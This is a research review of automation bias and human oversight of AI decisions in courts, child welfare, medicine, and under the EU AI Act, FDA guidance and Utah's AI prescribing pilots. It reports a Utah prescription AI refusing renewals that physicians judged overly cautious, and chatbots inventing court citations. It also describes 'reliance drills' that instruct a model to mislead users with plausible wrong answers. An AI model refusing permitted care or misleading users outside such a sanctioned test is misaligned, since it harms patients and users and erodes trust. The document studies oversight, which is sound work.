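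*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before they stood for re-election, and went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed. Public scrutiny made these judges follow the algorithm more without making their decisions more accurate, which is a reason to be careful about accountability as a remedy.

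Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the research on courts doesn't suggest overreliance. Frequent overrides rule out the possibility that judges always defer. But a judge can reject many good recommendations and still accept most of the bad ones, so the number of overrides doesn't show how well judges catch errors.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how staff respond when a system in daily use goes wrong. Staff on the county's telephone hotline decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a computer also showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. The fault caused errors in some of the records the computer received, often replacing values with zeros, so the score shown was sometimes too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues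 later calculated what each score should have been and compared it with what the workers did.

The workers paid attention to the tool but didn't follow it blindly. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that it would have placed in its highest-risk category, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30% of the others. Of the families they investigated, more than half of those whose score had been too low then received services, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers seem to have been right to worry about them.

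Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. The system flagged the cases it rated highest-risk for investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as evidence that workers were more likely to override a flag when it was wrong. The difference supports that reading but is small, and workers still investigated mistakenly flagged cases at a rate well above the 45% for all cases.

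Some of that excess may be automation bias. The cases flagged by mistake may also have been riskier than average, so that workers would have investigated many of them without a flag. The researchers couldn't reconstruct which earlier cases the fault would have affected, so they had no unaided decisions for comparison. Workers may also have investigated some cases because closing them required a supervisor's approval, which made closing a case more trouble than investigating it.

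The setting also made these errors unusually easy to catch. Workers heard the call and could look up the correct records in another system. They had learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. The wrong scores were often off by only a little. Still, these were experienced staff making real decisions about children, and they noticed many errors without being told to expect them.

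### Incidents, logs and surveys

Lawyers have repeatedly filed court documents citing cases that a chatbot had invented. Each filing is a clear failure to check, because looking up a citation takes a few minutes and a lawyer who files a false one risks a penalty. These incidents show that high stakes and professional training don't always prevent people from accepting a chatbot's errors.

The known court filings that cite cases invented by chatbots can't show how often this happens. Suppose courts have found 1,000 of them. That would be 1% of chatbot-assisted filings if lawyers had made 100,000 in total, but 0.01% if they had made 10 million. Nobody knows the total, or how many false citations went unnoticed. A rising count could mean that lawyers are becoming more careless, that more of them are using chatbots, or that judges are checking more often.

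Medical negligence claims have the same limitation. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body handling claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. A claim isn't a finding of fault, and patients can only complain about errors they discover. With the figures used earlier, a system that is wrong 3% of the time would cause 9,000 new mistakes in a million cases, so even a long list of incidents is compatible with a low rate and a large overall benefit.

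Usage logs solve part of this problem because they count every case. They can record how often a programmer keeps a suggested line of code or a clerk accepts a suggested entry. But an acceptance rate measures how often people agree with the system, and a log rarely records whether the suggestion was right or what the person would have done without it. If a system is right 97% of the time, an acceptance rate of 97% could come from people who reject only the wrong suggestions or from people who reject 3% of suggestions at random.

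Surveys of workers are weaker evidence, because people who miss an error usually don't know they missed it. Their reports about checking are also unreliable, as the phantom memories of Mosier's pilots showed. If most workers in a survey say they always check an AI's answers, that may show little more than what they think they should do.

Surveys are more useful when researchers can compare the answers with records. Angelova and colleagues asked the judges in their bail study which factors mattered when setting monetary bail. The less accurate judges gave much more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate ones stressed mental health, drug use and money. These answers fit the pattern in the court records, and the researchers needed those records to know which judges' habits were better.

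### Where field and laboratory agree, and where they clash

Both kinds of research find that people often don't follow the advice they are given. The clinicians in Cabitza's simulations changed their answers in 28% of disagreements with the AI. In Dane County, seeing the tool's recommendation reduced the judge's disagreements with it by about a fifth. The figures are not exactly comparable, since the second is a net change, but in neither case did people automatically defer to the machine.

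They also agree that people can partly distinguish good output from bad. The hotline workers did this with the faulty scores, as did the participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, but both groups still missed a large share of the errors.

The experiments and field trials appear to disagree about harm. In some experimental groups, wrong advice reduced the number of correct answers by more than half, whereas MASAI found no overall harm and the Dane County trial found no change in accuracy. Most of this difference arises because the experiments looked at cases in which the AI was wrong, while the field trials averaged over all cases. As the mammography estimate shows, a successful trial could hide an effect as large as those in the laboratory. Sánchez adds that trials usually have enough participants to detect a benefit but seldom enough to detect harm, so a lack of strong evidence of harm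 isn't evidence of safety.

Researchers do disagree about which tasks lead people to follow machines too readily. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias has mostly studied diagnosis, where there is a right answer that a person could in principle find, while research on algorithm aversion has mostly studied predictions of what people will do. The court studies fit that division. But Ziadeh and Knoche report that most of the studies in their survey that found automation bias involved predictions, and they suggest that people rely on AI more when a task is uncertain. Many of those studies used crowd workers with no stake in the outcome, so the type of task and the type of participant may be confounded.

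It is also unclear how reliance on advice changes with experience. Judges in Virginia appeared to use the risk scores less as the years passed, while the Polish doctors may have come to depend on their software within three months. One explanation, which an hour-long experiment can't test, is that people stop using advice they don't find helpful and grow dependent on advice they do.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to deliberately show hotline workers faulty scores. Researchers could instead withhold advice in a random share of cases, whether or not it was correct, as in Dane County, and later identify the cases in which the system had been wrong. Comparing decisions on those cases with and without the advice would directly measure automation bias at work. If the system is wrong 3% of the time, about 6,700 cases would provide 100 errors with advice and 100 without.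 Many organisations handle that many cases in a year, but the method works only where someone eventually learns the right answer.

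## How laws and safety reports use the evidence

Some official documents warn about automation bias, and the experiments support most of those warnings. Other documents rely on a human reviewer to catch an AI's mistakes, usually without citing evidence that reviewers can.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for policymakers, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Most claims in its short passage on automation bias match the studies behind them, but a few go beyond what those studies found.

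Bengio and colleagues mainly claim that the bias persists with new AI tools. For AI-assisted decisions, including diagnosis, they cite four works, among them the mammography experiment and Qazi's trial. Neither of those two had an unaided comparison, and of the two, only Qazi's small trial used a new AI tool. The larger experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which had an unaided comparison, would have supported the claim better. The claim is still correct, and the chatbot experiments on film questions and puzzles strengthen it. But "persists" can only mean that the bias also occurs with newer tools, because experiments that last an hour or two can't show whether it fades with experience.

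Bengio and colleagues also write that the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Their only source for this is Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review, which examined whether the bias depends on doing several tasks at once or on how hard the aid's output is to check. The review is a good source on tasks, but it was not about accountability. A more obvious source on accountability is the 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which Bengio and colleagues cite for other points. The benefit of accountability did not clearly extend to professional pilots, so a claim stronger than "appears to vary" would be hard to support.

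In the largest experiment in the passage, by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), 2,784 participants reviewed suggested labels for data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, and those with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer. The effort result fits the maze experiments, and may reflect participants sensibly saving time as much as a bias. The attitude result is a correlation, since researchers can't assign attitudes at random.

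Bengio and colleagues write that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. But in the Polish colonoscopy study behind this figure, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. The fall may not be due only to a loss of ability, because the mix of patients may also have changed.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

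Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them, stop them and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) quotes similar wording from the European Commission's 2021 proposal, so the idea predates nearly all the experiments with chatbots.

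The duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 of the EU AI Act depends on factual assumptions, though it cites no studies. The evidence supports the assumption that automation bias exists. It gives much less support to the assumption that knowing about the bias helps people resist it, since Skitka's training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A supplier could arguably comply with Article 14 by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual, even if no one measures whether overseers then catch more errors.

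*Automation Bias in the AI Act* also criticises the Act for placing the awareness duty on suppliers, when the organisation that uses the system decides how many cases each reviewer handles and what happens to staff who override it. The paper proposes that the Act's technical standards should reflect research on the bias and hold both suppliers and users accountable.

When a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than individuals, but they worked together rather than separately. How much a second check helps depends on whether the checkers make different mistakes. If each accepts half of all false matches, a quarter get through if their errors are independent, but half get through if both accept the same ones.

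### US guidance on clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices. A 2016 law exempts software that gives recommendations to health professionals if it meets four criteria, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The fourth is that the software must let professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

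In that document, which is not legally binding, FDA states that automation bias increases in urgent situations because users lack time to consider other information. It cites only a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings on decision aids for time-critical work. The paper is a reasonable source for a hypothesis about clinicians, but it doesn't establish the effect in hospitals. In the pathology experiment, experts moved slightly further towards the AI's estimates when they faced a countdown, but they didn't make more harmful changes.

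The FDA concludes that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. This reasoning would hold even if time pressure had no effect on automation bias.

According to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, FDA's 2026 revision removed a discussion of automation bias and time pressure, which allows more software to escape regulation. But the National Law Review points out that FDA now considers automation and urgency under the fourth criterion, and the passage on automation bias does appear there. FDA also says it won't enforce device requirements on software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. Most of the experiments also gave participants a single answer, so they are relevant to this kind of software.

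Much of the medical evidence, however, concerns products that can't qualify for the exemption. Software that analyses medical images remains a device, so the exemption doesn't cover the kinds of AI in the mammography, brain-scan and pathology experiments. Warnings about drug interactions can qualify, which makes the prescribing experiment a closer test. The fourth criterion concerns whether professionals can review a recommendation. The students in the prescribing experiment could check the alerts against a drug reference, but the faulty alerts still misled them.

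Some of FDA's other advice is more likely to help. FDA recommends that developers describe how they tested the software and show professionals what is known and unknown about the patient. Professionals can learn from the test results how accurate the software is, and facts about the patient may give them a reason to override it. FDA also says that some developers may need to run usability tests, which would be more useful if they included wrong recommendations and measured how often users caught them.

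### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm from any one mistake.

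How much the reviews can show depends on how many mistakes the physician notices. The table gives the highest error rate at which the physician would still find no mistakes in a stage 5% of the time. The weekly sample of 20 is an assumption.

| Review | Patients | If the physician notices every mistake | If the physician notices half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before treatment | 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
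| Review afterwards | 400 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| One weekly sample | 20 | 14% | 28% |

During the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient uses it. But a physician who sees the AI's choice before judging the case may miss errors that would otherwise have been obvious. If the AI is wrong for 3% of patients and the physician notices half of its mistakes, there is a 22% chance that the physician will find none among the stage's 100 patients. With so few patients, the physician could record a choice for each one before seeing the AI's. This would provide an independent judgment to compare with the AI's, though there is little evidence that it would improve the final decisions.

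Reviewing 400 more patients gives a better estimate of the error rate, but the physician may find a mistake only after the patient has started treatment. The AI may also have a good record by then, which tends to make people check less. Waiting a few weeks does let the reviewer see how patients responded, which the AI could not know.

Weekly samples can reveal that the AI has become less accurate, but they will miss most individual mistakes. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients a week and writes the wrong prescription for 1% of them. A physician who checks 20 of them each week and notices half of the mistakes in that sample will find one mistake about every ten weeks. In that time, about 100 patients will have received a wrong prescription.

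An earlier Utah pilot gives some idea of the results of these reviews. A company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, and the company's own physicians review the decisions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months, the physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's renewals and 69% of its refusals. They called the other refusals overly cautious, so they weren't just approving every decision. But they may have missed some of the AI's errors, so their agreement doesn't show that the AI was right.

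Doctronic's data also include a higher figure, 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first physician or a second one thought so. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so this step could only raise the figure. A second review of some of the approved renewals would show whether the first physicians had missed anything. Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the programme to be suspended in April, and the state has since started an independent review.

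In *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the Utah Department of Commerce asks companies to propose benchmarks for moving to the next phase and a plan for returning to an earlier one if results worsen. A benchmark such as reaching the 100th or 500th patient shows only how long the AI has been in use. A better benchmark would be the AI's estimated error rate, adjusted for mistakes that reviewers miss.

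### Green's objection to oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Green argues that these policies rely on people to judge an algorithm's output and override it when it is wrong, which research suggests they can't do reliably. In his view, oversight then creates a false sense of security, makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable, and lets the agency and the supplier shift the blame to front-line staff. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, with public review of both before they adopt the algorithm.

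The evidence supports the demand for proof that oversight works better than it supports a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. About 90% of the judges in one American city did worse than the algorithm would have. But the judge in Dane County was right not to always follow the tool, and the hotline workers in Allegheny County noticed many faulty scores. Whether oversight works seems to depend on who reviews what, so an agency can't assume it will work in a new setting.

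One reply to Green is that imperfect review may still catch some errors. Suppose an AI is wrong in 30 of 1,000 cases and a reviewer corrects six of them. The reviewer will probably also overturn some right decisions. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, review does more harm than good once the reviewer overturns more than six of the 970 right decisions, or about 0.6%. More false alarms are acceptable if an objection only sends the case to someone else for a second look, because a false alarm then takes up time instead of causing an error.

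Another reply is that review makes someone responsible. A named official can explain a decision and reconsider it on appeal, even if that official seldom catches errors. But this person may have had little chance of preventing the mistake. Hunter and colleagues cite a 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian. The software made no allowance for jaywalkers, but police said the crash would have been "entirely avoidable" if the driver had paid more attention to the road. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

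Governments can also assign responsibility without depending on the reviewer. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Nolla Health* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the system. The company's terms of service may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. A patient can therefore seek compensation from the company without having to show that a physician should have noticed the mistake.

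These replies are good reasons to keep human reviewers, but they don't justify approving a system that would be too dangerous without a reviewer unless someone has measured how many of the system's errors the reviewer catches.

### Drills with planted errors

Hunter and colleagues propose to measure overreliance with "reliance drills", in which an organisation secretly puts mistakes into an AI's advice and records whether staff notice. Bengio and colleagues list the idea among possible remedies. An investigator can edit the advice by hand or instruct a language model to mislead the user. For example, Hunter's team instructed GPT-4o Mini to give a wrong answer, with a plausible explanation, to a question about heart sounds that it usually answered correctly without that instruction.

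Before a drill, the organisation decides what kind of mistake to plant and assesses the risk. Afterwards, it checks for harm and helps staff who missed the mistake, starting with a simple warning. In Hunter and colleagues' main example, an AI drafts doctors' emails to patients, and a drill alters one in every thousand. The system blocks the altered email even if the doctor tries to send it. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, as in nuclear command, they would run drills only in a separate training environment.

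Companies already test their staff with fake scam emails in much the same way. But drills could make staff anxious or too suspicious of good advice, and some might switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. An organisation should therefore track how often staff reject correct advice as well as how often they accept incorrect advice.

Drills would give an organisation a set of cases where it knows the AI's advice was wrong, which most workplace data lack. Staff would be doing their usual work, with their usual caseload and experience. The results could also improve estimates of the AI's error rate. If a physician finds 3 real errors in 500 prescriptions and catches 12 of 20 planted ones, the best estimate is that there were 5 real errors. Allowing for the small number of planted errors gives a range of about 4 to 8, and allowing for chance in the number of real errors would widen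 it. The estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, which is difficult to ensure.

Drills are better for assessing an organisation than individuals. A doctor who handles 50 AI-drafted emails a day would face about 12 drills a year. If the doctor misses 6 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 21% to 79%. A hospital with 100 such doctors would have 1,200 results. If those results are independent, the hospital could estimate its average miss rate for those kinds of error to within about 3 percentage points. To learn how staff respond to mistakes in general, it would need drills with many different errors.

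A failed drill also doesn't prove overreliance, even by Hunter and colleagues' definition, under which people are overreliant if they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. To show that, the organisation would have to give the same cases to similar staff without the AI's advice.

Hunter and colleagues suggest a trial to test whether drills work. About 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions without AI, with AI, or with AI plus one or two drills followed by feedback. The researchers would count the questions that more students answered correctly without AI than with it. But even if the AI had no effect, nearly half of the questions would meet that criterion by chance. A better test would add the same wrong advice to later questions in both AI groups, then compare how often each group accepted it and how often each rejected correct advice.
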